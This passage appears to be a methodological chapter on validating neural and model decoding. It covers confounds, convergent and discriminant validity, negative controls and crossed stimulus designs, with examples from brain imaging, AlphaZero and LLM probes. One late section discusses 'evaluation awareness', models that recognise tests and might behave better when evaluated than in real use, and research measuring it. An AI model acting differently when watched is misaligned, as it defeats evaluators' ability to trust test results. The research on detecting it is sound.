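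Even a small chance of a shared confound can greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose the researcher is 95% sure that length is the only confound, but thinks there is a 5% chance that an overlooked one affects all four properties. Without any real representation, the probability of four successes is then $0.95 \times 0.0009 + 0.05 \times 0.6561$, or about 0.034, and the ratio drops from 455 to about 12. Testing four more balanced properties would not raise the ratio again (it would be about 8), because the shared confound predicts success on those too. After a handful of properties, it is therefore more useful to rule out shared confounds than to test more properties.

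A sceptic might instead suggest that each property has its own confound. Edible things may have more common names, and indoor things may have names that children learn earlier. Suppose each of the three balanced properties has a 30% chance of having an overlooked confound that makes it decodable with probability 0.9. Each property can then be decoded with probability 0.34 even if it isn't represented, and the ratio for four successes is again about 12. Testing more properties does help against this objection, because each additional success still multiplies the ratio by more than 2. The sceptic also has to name a new confound for every property, and the researcher can test each one.

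### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists worked out a similar argument for personality tests in the 1950s. Nobody can observe a person's anxiety directly and compare it with a test score, so evidence that a test measures anxiety has to be indirect. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, used the term "construct" for the attribute a test is supposed to reflect. They proposed judging the interpretation of a test by whether its scores fit the whole pattern of relations that a theory of the construct predicts.

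Their example is a hypothetical test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic aspiration, since ambitious students would sweat too. In further studies, the scores correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.55 with how badly people think after painful electric shocks. The scores have negligible correlations with social class, career aims and values, although they should correlate with these if the test measured academic aspiration. These negligible correlations matter as much as the substantial ones because they rule out academic aspiration as the explanation.

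Cronbach and Meehl also held that successful predictions about very different things support an interpretation more than successful predictions about similar things do. When the predictions draw on separate parts of the theory, another explanation is unlikely to fit them all equally well. In terms of the likelihood ratio, a property adds evidence to the extent that a successful test is more likely if the system represents the information than if the rival explanation is true.

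*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) distinguishes two requirements for validating a measure. Convergent validity means independent attempts to measure the same trait agree. Discriminant validity means a measure does not agree too closely with measures of traits it is supposed to differ from. Campbell and Fiske argued that every test score reflects both a trait and a method, such as an interview or a questionnaire, and that researchers can separate the two only by measuring several traits with several methods.

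A reanalysis of Burwen and Campbell's study of attitudes shows why it helps to test several related properties. In interviews, people's attitudes toward their father correlated 0.64 with their attitudes toward their boss. Most of that correlation seems to have come from using interviews to measure both, rather than from a general attitude toward authority. The researchers had also measured the same attitudes with a checklist of traits. Attitude toward the boss on the checklist correlated −0.10 with attitude toward the boss in the interview, and only 0.19 with attitude toward the father in the interview.

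In decoding, the method is everything that the labels have in common: the stimuli, the recording session, the prompt template and the analysis. Four properties decoded from one set of recordings resemble four traits measured in one interview, so a shared confound can make them all succeed. The natural remedy is a change of method. The researcher could show pictures of the same things, which have no word length, and check whether the properties are still decodable. (With human volunteers this is not perfect, since people may silently name what they see.)

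Language model evaluations are a recent example of one variable influencing many scores. Researchers have tried to extract a few underlying capabilities from large collections of benchmark results, using the statistical models that psychologists apply to intelligence tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that these extracted capabilities are often proxies for the language model's size. Bigger models do better on nearly everything, so adding benchmarks does not separate mathematical reasoning from size. Kearns had to include size explicitly in the statistical model to remove the dominant factor.

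For the noun study, convergent and discriminant results can tell three explanations apart:

| Result | Kind of evidence | The system represents what nouns mean | The system registers only length | One confound touches every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Living" is decodable | Convergent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The three other properties are decodable | Convergent | Yes | No | Yes |
| An unrelated property is decodable | Discriminant | No | No | Yes |
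| Among living nouns alone, short words get higher "living" scores | Discriminant | No, if the decoder reads only meaning | Yes | Depends on the confound |

No single row distinguishes all three. If a study reports only the convergent results, readers cannot tell representation from a shared confound, however many properties the study includes.

The bottom row is the discriminant check that Klein uses for probes. The researcher takes stimuli with the same value of the target property, computes an AUROC for how well the decoder's score ranks them by the confound, and measures how far that AUROC is from 0.5. Among the living nouns, the distance is 0.5 for a decoder that uses only length, because it ranks them perfectly by length, and about zero for one that uses only meaning.

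Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a more lenient criterion, which requires only that an algorithm predict the intended outcome better than an unintended one. It is more lenient because some overlap is inevitable when the outcomes are correlated, and researchers rarely have a principled threshold for how much is too much. In an admissions example, the test showed that the algorithm predicted the intended outcome better than it predicted gender, but could not show the same for race. Coston treats the result for race as inconclusive because the test is designed to avoid passing a bad algorithm and may also fail a good one.

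A comparison like this would catch a decoder that reads only the length of the nouns, since its output predicts length perfectly and "living" only 80% of the time, but it could miss a decoder that mixes the two properties. For example, the readout $T + \alpha N$ from Klein's argument, with "living" as $T$ and "short" as $N$, has an AUROC of 1 for "living" and 0.96 for "short" on these nouns. It predicts the target better than the confound, yet among living nouns it ranks every short word above every long one.

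Social scientists now use the same distinctions for embeddings, the lists of numbers by which language models represent texts. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) recommends discriminant evidence as the main test of whether a measure built from embeddings merely tracks topic or style. It pairs this with incremental validity, meaning that the measure still has its own signal in a linear model that includes the nuisance variables.

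### Choosing the properties

A set of properties is only informative if its members relate differently to each plausible confound. Before collecting data, the researcher can make a table with a row for each property and a column for each confound, such as length, word frequency and source dataset, and fill in the agreement rates. If every entry in a column is far from 0.5, that confound could explain the whole set. The researcher then has to change the stimuli, add properties balanced against that confound, or control for it another way.

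In *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022) probed embeddings of 5,436 survey questions for four properties: the basic concept behind a question (such as "feelings"), its concrete concept (such as "happiness"), its formulation and its length. Length was strongly associated with the other three, so they trained each probe on questions of some lengths and tested it on questions of different lengths.

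Word identity was a second shared confound. Vectors that assigned random numbers to each word let a probe identify concrete concepts perfectly, because particular words revealed the concept. Fang and colleagues made that task harder by having the probe match questions to a similar concept, such as "the importance of success" for "the importance of achievement". The probe had not seen the exact test concepts in training. Random vectors then scored 44 to 55%, and embeddings from trained models scored 71 to 93%. For the 13 basic concepts, no trained embedding did better than random vectors, which reached 19.8%.

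The embeddings' success on concrete concepts and failure on basic ones together suggest that they capture specific topics but miss more abstract categories, or at least that a linear probe does not find those categories. Someone who had tested only the concrete concepts might have concluded more broadly that the embeddings represent what survey questions are about.

Testing two properties that agree on almost every stimulus is little better than testing one. If they agree on a share $c$ of the stimuli, their rates of agreement with any confound can differ by at most $1 - c$. Suppose "living" and "able to grow" agree on 95% of the nouns. Since length agrees with "living" on 80% of the nouns, it must agree with "able to grow" on at least 75%, so decoding both barely tests the length explanation. A second property that agrees with length on only 50% of the nouns would have to disagree with "living"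 on at least 30%.

Properties can also be confounds for each other. If 60% of the edible nouns and 40% of the inedible ones name living things, a system that represents only "living" will give 60% accuracy for "edible", which is as high as many real decoding scores. Researchers should therefore also apply the formula to every pair of properties, treating each in turn as the confound.

Klein found a strong effect of this kind in restaurant reviews, where people who like the service usually like the food too. When a review was edited to reverse the opinion of the service, the scores of all the probes with near-best accuracy for that opinion moved by 84 to 119% of the gap between the two classes. Edits to the opinion of the food moved the same probes' scores by anywhere from −10% to 89% of the gap. The convergent evidence was excellent for every probe, but the discriminant evidence ranged from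 good to very poor. A researcher could therefore decode opinions of service, food, noise and decor from a model that represented only whether the reviewer enjoyed the visit.

Campbell and Fiske advise including at least two traits, and preferably two sets of traits, that should, in theory, be independent of each other. For nouns, that might mean testing "living" and "edible" alongside size and typical location. The range of properties tested also limits how general the conclusion can be, so testing four properties of animals cannot show that a system represents the meanings of nouns in general.

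The argument works only if the researcher chooses the properties before seeing the results. Suppose someone tries 20 properties that are unrelated to length, each with a 0.1 chance of succeeding even if it isn't represented. If none of them is represented, there is still a 32% chance that at least three succeed. Reported together with "living" and without the 17 or so failures, those three would look like the result that favored representation by 455 to 1. Reporting all 20 would correct this, and the full results would count heavily against representation.

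The same applies to dropping a property that failed. If "found indoors" is not decodable, the researcher may decide that location was never part of a noun's meaning. The researcher may well be right, but Cronbach and Meehl require new data after any such change to the theory, because the data that prompted the change can't also test it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) similarly advises researchers to specify how a language model's capability, such as reasoning, relates to particular tasks and to other capabilities before they build tests for it.

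An established theory can supply the list of properties to test. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses theory to choose which dimensions of language models' explanations of social situations to probe. In all five models, these probes consistently outperformed probes trained on shuffled labels. Choosing the properties from theory prevents selective reporting but does not control for confounds, and the paper does not claim to have removed every correlation with wording or context.

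The set should also include properties that the system has no reason to represent, which a classifier should fail to decode. Other fields call these negative controls. Coston gives the example of studies of a new law, which often look for its effect in the years before it came into force. Any apparent effect in those years must have another cause. Likewise, if a classifier can decode a property that the system should not represent, the researcher has to suspect a confound or a mistake that affects the main results too.

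An arbitrary property is not always a useful control. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a guidance paper for medical research, requires that the control be subject to the same confounding as the variable of interest. It also calls for defining the source and expected direction of the bias beforehand. Suppose a researcher takes edible nouns from cookbooks and inedible ones from hardware catalogues. Whether a noun has an odd number of letters is a poor control because it has nothing to do with which text the noun came from, so failing to decode it would not rule out the confound. A better control uses only edible nouns and tries to decode which of two cookbooks each came from. Success would show that information about a noun's source text can be decoded.

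Even this control is incomplete, because two cookbooks resemble each other more than a cookbook resembles a catalogue. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, points out that biases in opposite directions can cancel and produce a clean result despite confounding. A control can also fail because of a problem that doesn't affect the main result. More generally, Campbell and Fiske noted that a researcher can show that a measure differs from the other traits included in a study, but not from all other traits.

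Including a statement that contradicts the others in a questionnaire can help show whether a language model's answers reflect a trait. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) describes findings that models may agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", which suggests a tendency to agree with any statement. If the questionnaire had only included statements about enjoying company, agreement with them would have looked like convergent evidence of extroversion.

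### What the successes support

Suppose the noun study meets all these conditions, and its results are 82% for "living", 68% for "edible", 71% for "larger than a shoebox" and 66% for "found indoors", with the unrelated properties at chance. These results support the claim that the system represents something of what the nouns mean. They don't show where the 82% comes from, because word length alone could still produce 80%. To claim that "living" specifically is represented, or that it is represented better than size, a researcher needs evidence from nouns whose length doesn't predict whether they name living things.

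The other successes do make it more plausible that "living" is represented as well. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar case, a questionnaire that compares a young person's interests with those of people happily employed in various occupations. College students with high scores for engineering were mostly working as engineers 19 years later. This alone is weak evidence for the other occupations' scores, since interest in engineering may settle unusually early. But if 30 of the scores had matched later careers as the theory predicts, they think it would be quibbling to have no confidence in the thirty-first. In the noun study, "living" is like the thirty-first score. The case for it rests on the theory that a system which registers whether things are edible, large or found indoors probably also registers whether they are alive.

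The strength of that inference depends on the system. It is reasonable for a person reading ordinary words. But in a small network trained only to sort groceries, "edible" and "found indoors" might be decodable because the training required them, while "living" might not be represented at all.

Decoders can also draw on meaning and visual form together. *Decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings across 723 participants* (2024) compared the wrong words its decoders picked with the correct ones by first letter, last letter, number of letters and part of speech. The errors reflected grammar as well as some perceptual features, and the results suggested that decoders for reading rely partly on visual responses. Training the decoders to predict word embeddings, which capture meaning, did not prevent them from using visual information.

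One failure among four related properties is weak evidence against the general claim. Even if the system represents all four, and each test independently has a 0.8 probability of success, all four will succeed only 41% of the time. Cronbach and Meehl held that one sound finding against a theory is enough to refute it, but a single decoding failure is harder to interpret than their account would suggest. The failure is stronger evidence when the property that failed is the one balanced against a confound that could explain all the other successes.

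## Studies that decoded many related properties

In *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (2009), Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues used fMRI to predict 218 semantic features of nouns, then combined the predictions to identify nouns that were absent from the training data. Nine people viewed 60 nouns, five from each of 12 categories such as animals, tools and vehicles. They saw each noun with a small line drawing and thought about the object's properties for several seconds. The researchers recorded each person's response to each noun six times and averaged the six recordings into a single pattern.

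Crowd workers supplied the features by answering 218 questions about every noun, such as "is it manmade?" and "can you hold it?", on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes). The decoder has two stages:

$$\text{activity } x \;\xrightarrow{\;S\;}\; \text{predicted answers } \hat f \;\xrightarrow{\;L\;}\; \text{word}.$$

Stage $S$ consists of 218 linear regressions, each predicting the answer to one question from the activity of 500 voxels. Stage $L$ compares the predicted answers with the crowd's answers for each candidate word and picks the closest match. The decoder can therefore identify "bear" without training on brain recordings for that word, if the regressions have learned from other nouns which activity goes with being wild or hard to hold.

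The researchers trained the decoder on 58 nouns, tested it on the remaining two, and repeated this for all 1,770 pairs. The decoder chose the right noun 80.9% of the time on average, with individual participants ranging from 71.9% to 90.3%. In a harder test with 941 candidate nouns, it ranked the right one first on 26 of 540 attempts, while random guessing would average less than one success. The near misses were often similar in meaning to the right noun. For one participant's recording of "bear", the closest words after "bear" itself were "fox", "wolf", "yak" and "gorilla".

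Testing on new nouns rules out the repeated-stimulus problem, but the accuracy for whole words reveals little about how many features were decodable. Suppose the activity registered only one property, which divides the 60 nouns in half. Of the 1,770 pairs, 900 have one noun from each half. A decoder that gets all of these right and guesses on the other 870 scores

$$\frac{900 + 435}{1770} \approx 75\%.$$

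With two unrelated properties, which divide the nouns into four groups of 15, the same calculation gives 88%. An average of 81% could therefore come from two properties that the decoder decodes fairly well, or from many that it decodes badly. The 218 properties also overlap a lot, since "is it an animal?" and "is it manmade?" have opposite answers for most of these nouns.

The property that separates the pairs might be visual. Each noun always appeared with the same drawing, and drawings of animals resemble each other more than they resemble drawings of tools. Palatucci and colleagues plotted the predictions for ten questions about "bear" and "dog", but didn't report the accuracy for individual questions across all the nouns. They also didn't test whether a description of the drawings would identify the nouns equally well. A second set of features, based on how often each noun occurs with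 5,000 common words in a large collection of text, gave an accuracy of 69.7%. These counts contain no direct information about the drawings, but nouns that occur in similar texts often name things that look alike, so this result doesn't rule out a visual explanation.

In *Feature Selection Methods for Zero-Shot Learning of Neural Activity*, Caceres, Roos and colleagues (2017) applied the same 218 features to recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain. Six epilepsy patients named the same 60 drawings aloud, and the analysis stopped 750 milliseconds after each drawing appeared to limit contamination from speech. Unseen nouns could be identified from these recordings as well as from fMRI. A quirk of fMRI is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a visual confound would affect both experiments because they used the same drawings.

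*A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation* (Just, Cherkassky and colleagues, 2010) analysed fMRI patterns for nouns presented without drawings, so pictures can't explain its results. It used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated measurements, and found three main semantic factors, labelled manipulation, shelter and eating. Each factor had three or four locations in the brain that are also active together in tasks without language, such as miming the use of a tool. The result suggests that long lists of features reduce to a few dimensions in fMRI data, so decoding 218 features of concrete nouns may amount to only a handful of separate tests.

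### When every hypothesis predicts success

Gauthier and Ivanova (2018), in *Does the brain represent words?*, took this kind of decoding a step further and showed how little a series of successes can mean. They used existing fMRI recordings from people reading 384 sentences. Instead of features rated by people, they decoded the internal vectors that seven language models computed for the same sentences. Developers had trained these models for very different purposes:

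| Model | Purpose |
|---|---|
| GloVe | Capturing which words occur together |
| Skip-thought | Language modelling |
| InferSent | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
| DisSent | Understanding how sentences connect in a discourse |
| ConvS2S | Translation |
| Order embeddings | Matching captions to images |
| IMDB model | Judging whether a text is positive or negative |

For each person and model, a linear regression predicted the model's vector for each sentence from that person's brain activity. The researchers then ranked all 384 sentences by how close their vectors were to the prediction. The correct sentence would have an average rank of 0 with a perfect decoder and 192 with guessing. The best decoders had an average rank of about 100, and decoding was better than chance for every model except the sentiment model. The top four models, GloVe, skip-thought, InferSent and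 DisSent, did not differ significantly from one another.

These six successes don't show that readers translate each sentence and look for a matching picture while judging what follows from it. We would expect each model to be decodable under any of the competing hypotheses about what the brain computes. The likelihood ratio for each success is therefore close to 1, and all six together barely change the odds.

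Gauthier and Ivanova looked for the reason by predicting each model's vectors from those of the other models. The vectors of the four most decodable models were relatively easy to predict from each other, which suggests they share information that is also present in the brain activity. The method doesn't show what that information is. It might be the topic of the sentence, which is useful for all seven tasks, or something cruder such as sentence length.

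The sentiment model's failure is hard to interpret because the brain activity may contain little information about sentiment, or this narrowly trained model's vectors may represent the sentences badly. Gauthier and Ivanova recommend dividing the features into visual, syntactic, semantic and discourse sets and measuring how much of the activity each set explains. They also want researchers to commit to a mechanism. They cite a model of visual cortex that computes its features with filters resembling those of early visual areas, so its success supports a claim about how the brain processes the image.

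### Following features over time

A confound can also affect when a property becomes decodable. If a classifier separates animals from tools by the shapes in the pictures, it should succeed as soon as the brain registers the shapes. In *Tracking neural coding of perceptual and semantic features of concrete nouns*, Sudre, Pomerleau and colleagues (2012) used MEG to track perceptual and semantic features through the half second in which a person understands a noun. The perceptual features became decodable earlier than the semantic ones.

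This order is only moderate evidence that the semantic features have their own representation. The EEG results for scrambled pictures showed that late activity can also carry visual information. The start of successful decoding also depends on signal strength. If "manmade" leaves a weaker trace than the amount of ink in a drawing, its decoding will take longer to reach statistical significance, even if both traces begin at the same time.

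In an MEG study by Ghazaryan, van Vliet and colleagues (2023), *Cortical time-course of evidence accumulation during semantic processing*, people silently named pictures. Information at different levels accumulated gradually and then plateaued. The timing of the plateau varied between people and between sets of features, so no single moment separates visual from semantic processing for everyone.

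Written words avoid many of these visual confounds, because a word's printed size does not scale with the size of the object it names. Borghesani, Buiatti and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Perceptual Dimensions of Word Meaning Are Recovered Rapidly*, recorded MEG while people read single words that varied in the real-life size of the object, how strongly it is associated with a typical sound, and its semantic category. They chose the words so that these three dimensions varied independently, so a decoder for size could not succeed by using category information alone.

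They found that readers recovered the perceptual and conceptual dimensions in parallel. This does not necessarily contradict the study by Sudre and colleagues, in which decoding of perceptual features began earlier. A drawing's shape is visible as soon as the drawing appears, but a reader has to recognise the word "elephant" before the animal's size can matter.

### Position and category along the visual pathway

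Researchers can compare how well several properties are decoded at successive stages of the monkey visual system. In one experiment, researchers recorded from macaques in area V4 and in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), which comes later in the pathway and supports object recognition. The monkeys saw 5,760 images of 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories, including animals, boats, chairs and faces. The researchers randomised each object's position, size and pose, and placed it in front of a randomly chosen photograph. Boats were no more likely than other objects to appear against water, so a classifier could not use the background to recognise them.

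In the experiment, linear decoders recovered position, size and pose better from IT than from V4. IT also better matched the pattern of human performance across these properties. Many people regard them as low-level properties, which early areas register and later areas discard so that a chair looks like a chair wherever it stands. The decoding results contradict that account, which predicts better linear decoding from V4.

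This trend is harder to attribute to a confound than a high score is. If the decoder had relied on some simple feature of the images, it should have done better with the earlier area. V4 must contain the information that IT receives from it, but apparently in a less explicit form. The cluttered backgrounds also matter, because a weighted sum of the pixels is enough to find the horizontal position of a single bright shape on a black screen. An experiment with such images would not have tested the later area fairly.

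The same pattern appeared in an artificial network trained only to sort photographs into categories. Its last hidden layer gave the best decoding of every property, including object position, which the training had not required it to report. A researcher might well have chosen position as a negative control for such a network, expecting decoding to fail, and then mistaken its success for evidence of a confound.

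Properties that vary independently in the images may still change the activity along the same directions. In a *factorized* representation, different properties change it along different directions. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* analysed existing recordings and found that category and position become more factorized along the macaque visual pathway. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* found that the direction for an object's position in V4 was at right angles to those for several features of the background. A decoder for position can then be unaffected by those features, provided the training images vary enough for it to find the right direction. The study also found that people could judge the position precisely while the background features changed.

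### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Chess positions have many properties that a program can calculate from the board, so each can be labelled exactly. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed a network that had learned chess only by playing against itself. They took concepts such as king safety, mobility and an overall score for the position from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own, including forks, pins and details of the pawn structure.

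The positions came from 100,000 human games, with duplicates removed. For each concept, the researchers trained linear probes at each of 20 layers and at many points during AlphaZero's training. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions and tested it on others. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the positions so that both answers were equally common. Because each layer has 16,384 activations, they trained the probes with a penalty on large weights that pushed most weights to zero.

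The scores followed several patterns across the layers and over training:

| Pattern | Example | Plausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High everywhere, even at the board input and before training | The number of pieces one player has | A linear probe can calculate this from the board itself |
| Rises with training and over several layers | Whether the opponent threatens checkmate | The network computes this or something closely related |
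| Rises, then falls in later layers | Threats; imbalance between the two sides' pieces | The network uses it as an intermediate step, or later layers encode it nonlinearly |
| Low even at its peak | Pawns on squares of the same colour as the bishop | The network doesn't represent it, or spreads it over too many activations for the probe |

Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 training steps, the probe after ten layers accounted for more than 75% of the variation in the overall Stockfish score, up from a very low figure early in training. A confound that a linear probe could read directly from the board would have produced a high figure from the start, so the rise rules out the simplest confounds. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers as a control.

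Neither control can rule out a confound that the network itself computes. AlphaZero learns to predict who will win, and the winning side tends to have more mobile pieces, a safer king and better threats. A probe might therefore predict all three to some extent from a network that represented only its chances of winning. The overall Stockfish score is even less independent, because Stockfish calculates it from the others. Decoding concepts that reveal little about who is ahead, such as whether both sides are competing for an open file, would be better evidence against this explanation.

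The errors of the probe for the Stockfish score show that an accurate decoder can still track a property other than its target. McGrath and colleagues examined the 0.05% of positions with the largest errors. In 12 of these, the probe rated White's chances much higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a capture in progress because its search continues until the exchange is over, but AlphaZero's network has to account for it. The probe had evidently picked up part of AlphaZero's own evaluation, which agrees with Stockfish's on most positions.

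McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that the network may contain a confound rather than the human concept, and explain that such confounds are difficult to remove in chess because the rules link the concepts. Suppose a queen blocks an enemy rook's attack on her king, and the rook can capture the queen. Moving the queen out of the rook's line would put the king in check, so "the queen can be captured" cannot change here without "the king is in check" changing too. Collecting more games would not separate the two concepts.

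### Building the classes from independent properties

Researchers can avoid this entanglement completely by using artificial images. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, made 18 classes of image by combining three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and two kinds of stroke (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, has clean ovals in a horizontal layout. Every combination is equally common, so knowing an image's layout doesn't help predict its shape.

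They studied five vision networks, three pretrained on large image collections and two not. They trained a linear probe for each property on some classes and tested it on others. In the harder version, the layout probe was trained on only three classes, all with clean ovals, and tested on the same layouts with different shapes or strokes. Accuracy was about 75%, where chance was 33% for layout and shape and 50% for stroke. The probes did better when trained on 15 classes and tested on the other three. In both versions, accuracy on the training classes was above 99%, so a conventional test would not have shown how much some probes depended on the particular combinations in their training data.

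Lovering and Pavlick then tested whether the networks represented the properties separately. They removed the direction in the activations that best separated the layouts and retrained the probes. Layout became hard to decode, while shape and stroke usually remained decodable. They found the same pattern when they removed shape or stroke, although removing one property sometimes made the others harder to decode when the probes had been trained on few combinations of properties.

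The properties failed the last test. If a classifier recognises a "dax" partly by its layout, removing the layout direction should make it confuse a "dax" with the class that differs only in layout. But a linear classifier for the 18 class names still told such classes apart far better than chance. It must have used some other part of the activations, perhaps a separate representation of each combination. The removal method may also explain the result, since it removed only one linear direction. Removing more directions damaged all the properties, including those meant to be preserved.

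A further experiment deliberately confounded colour with class. In the training images, each class had its own colour 90%, 99% or 100% of the time, while in the test images colour varied independently of class. At 99%, classifiers using the pretrained networks still reached 75% accuracy on the test images (chance was 5.6%). Even when colour predicted class perfectly in training, the classifiers classified images by shape about half the time. The size of the confound's effect depended on the network.

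### Logical relations as a property set

When the target property is truth, logic supplies the related tests. If a probe identifies what a language model treats as true, its answers for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" should be opposites. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for saying that a probe has found something like a belief:

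- **Accuracy:** the probe is mostly right about statements on which the model should have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** its answers fit together across negations, combinations such as "A and B", and different wordings of the same claim.
- **Uniformity:** the same probe works across subjects, such as geography and arithmetic.
- **Use:** the model relies on the representation when it produces its output.

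In earlier experiments, the two philosophers had found that one probe met the first requirement but failed the second. Azaria and Mitchell had trained it on statements without negations, such as "penguins can fly". Its accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated statements. Some training on other negated statements did not solve the problem.

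Negation is a demanding test because it reverses a statement's truth but keeps most of its words. Suppose a probe responds to how often the main words occur together, and this agrees with the truth for 85% of plain statements. Negating a statement about Paris and France keeps both names, so the probe gives the same answer, and its accuracy on negated statements drops to 15%. If half of the test statements are negated, it scores 50% overall. The observed scores near 50% don't prove that the probe used word associations, but any confound unaffected by "not" would have a similar effect.

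Coherence is useful because researchers can test it without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent probe should give "the number is even" and "the number is odd" probabilities that add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that coherence alone is too weak a requirement, because properties other than truth follow the same logic. If most Westerners believe a statement, for example, they will usually reject its negation. A probe for "most Westerners believe this" could therefore be accurate on well-known facts and roughly coherent across any number of negations and combinations of them.

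Uniformity raises the same difficulty, because a probe that tracks popular belief could work for geography as well as arithmetic. A failure of uniformity is easier to interpret. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work by Marks and Tegmark in which the direction that separated true from false statements differed even between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. The model might represent truth separately for each kind of statement, or the probes might have found something other than truth. In either case, one probe's score does not show what the model represents as true in general.

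### Six measures of evaluation awareness

AI safety researchers have also had to ask whether several tests measure the same thing. A language model shows "evaluation awareness" if it can tell when someone is testing it, which matters because it might behave better during a test than in real use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared six measures of this awareness across up to 37 open models. One was a linear probe that separated test-like from deployment-like prompts. The others measured behaviour, such as how well a model could sort chat transcripts into tests and real use, or how much its response to a harmful request depended on whether the prompt called the situation hypothetical.

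If all six measures reflected one capability, models that scored high on one should tend to score high on the others. Only one of the 15 correlations between pairs of measures was significant. Models that were better at recognising tests in transcripts were less affected by the framing of harmful requests ($\rho = -0.79$), even when the researchers controlled for model size. The probe score had almost no relation to how well the models recognised tests ($\rho = -0.11$). The measures therefore give little convergent evidence for a single trait, although each might have looked convincing in a separate paper.

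Prompt format explains part of the disagreement. Tests often use multiple-choice questions and other standard layouts, whereas real users write more casually. Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts that included tests and real requests in both formats. On these prompts, the best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. One model, Gemma 2 9B, fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508. It correctly classified over 90% of the tests in benchmark format but almost none of the real requests in that format, so it had been responding to the layout.

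The probes appeared more robust. Nayan and colleagues trained them on the original prompts and tested them on reworded versions of new prompts. The AUROC stayed at or above 0.98, even though rewording reduced the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B's own answers from 57.5% to 33.8%. The probes therefore probably did not depend on exact phrases. However, rewording preserves the subject matter, so if the test-like and deployment-like prompts covered different subjects, a probe could have used that difference in both versions.

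The weak correlations also don't rule out a shared capability. Each correlation uses only 32 to 36 models, so it must be about 0.35 or stronger to be significant. The study may therefore have missed moderate relationships between some of the measures, especially if the individual scores are noisy.

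## Arranging stimuli so that property and confound come apart

In the 400-noun study, a classifier that used only length scored 80% for "living" because most of the living nouns were short. Suppose the researcher instead collects 100 nouns in each of four groups: short and living, long and living, short and nonliving, and long and nonliving. Half of each class is now short, so a classifier that uses only length scores 50%, however strongly the system encodes length. Statisticians call this crossing two factors, and a stimulus set that contains every combination is a factorial set.

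### Shape crossed with category

*Dissociations and Associations between Shape and Category Representations* (Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) used crossing to test whether brain regions that seem to respond to object categories are actually responding to shape. The stimuli were 54 greyscale pictures, one for each combination of six categories (minerals, animals, fruit and vegetables, musical instruments, sports articles and tools) and nine types of shape. Each animal therefore had a different type of shape, which it shared with one object from each of the other five categories.

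To check that the crossing had worked, they had sixteen people arrange the pictures by similarity of shape and by similarity of meaning. The two sets of judgements had a correlation of −0.01. Fourteen other people saw the pictures during fMRI. They analysed the scans with representational similarity analysis, a method related to decoding that measures how different the activity patterns are for each pair of pictures and correlates these differences with the judged ones. Because the two sets of judgements were unrelated, a region that registered only shape should have shown no correlation with the judgements of meaning.

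| Regions | Activity related to shape | Activity related to category |
|---|---|---|
| Early visual cortex; regions that prefer scenes | Yes | No |
| Regions of occipitotemporal cortex that prefer objects, faces, bodies or hands; superior parietal lobe | Yes | Yes |
| Inferior parietal lobe; a parietal region that prefers hands; dorsal prefrontal cortex | No | Yes |

The top row suggests that the design separated category from simple visual features. If the two had still been correlated in this set, category would probably have shown up in early visual cortex too. *Orthogonal Representations of Object Shape and Category in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports a similar trend. From primary visual cortex to the front of ventral temporal cortex, the paper's measure of category information rose from −6% to 40%, while shape information fell from 18% to 10%.

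Crossing shape with category does not separate category from every other visual property. Bracci and Op de Beeck argue that varying shape this much also varies other visual properties, so none of them is likely to explain the result. This seems right for properties tied to the outline, but animals of nine different shapes can still share fur or skin. Proklova and colleagues later addressed this by matching animate and inanimate objects for shape and also modelling texture, and the category patterns remained.

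In *On the partnership between neural representations of object categories and visual features*, Bracci, Ritchie and Op de Beeck compare crossing with the more common approach of using natural pictures and estimating the contribution of visual features statistically. They consider crossing the stronger test, partly because a negative result is informative. If the category effect disappears when shape is crossed with category, shape was probably producing it. They recommend using both approaches where possible.

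The main drawback of crossed sets is that they are unnatural. Outside the laboratory, shape is a useful clue to what an object is, so results from a set that removes this relationship may not reflect how the brain usually categorises things. Crossed sets also grow quickly, since each additional yes-or-no confound doubles the number of combinations.

### Evaluation context crossed with prompt format

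Crossing is often easier with text, because a language model can rewrite a prompt in another format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, did this for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, which differ in both format and purpose. Devbunova added the two missing combinations. Each probe used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations at the last token (word or word fragment) of the prompt. The last two columns give the share of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

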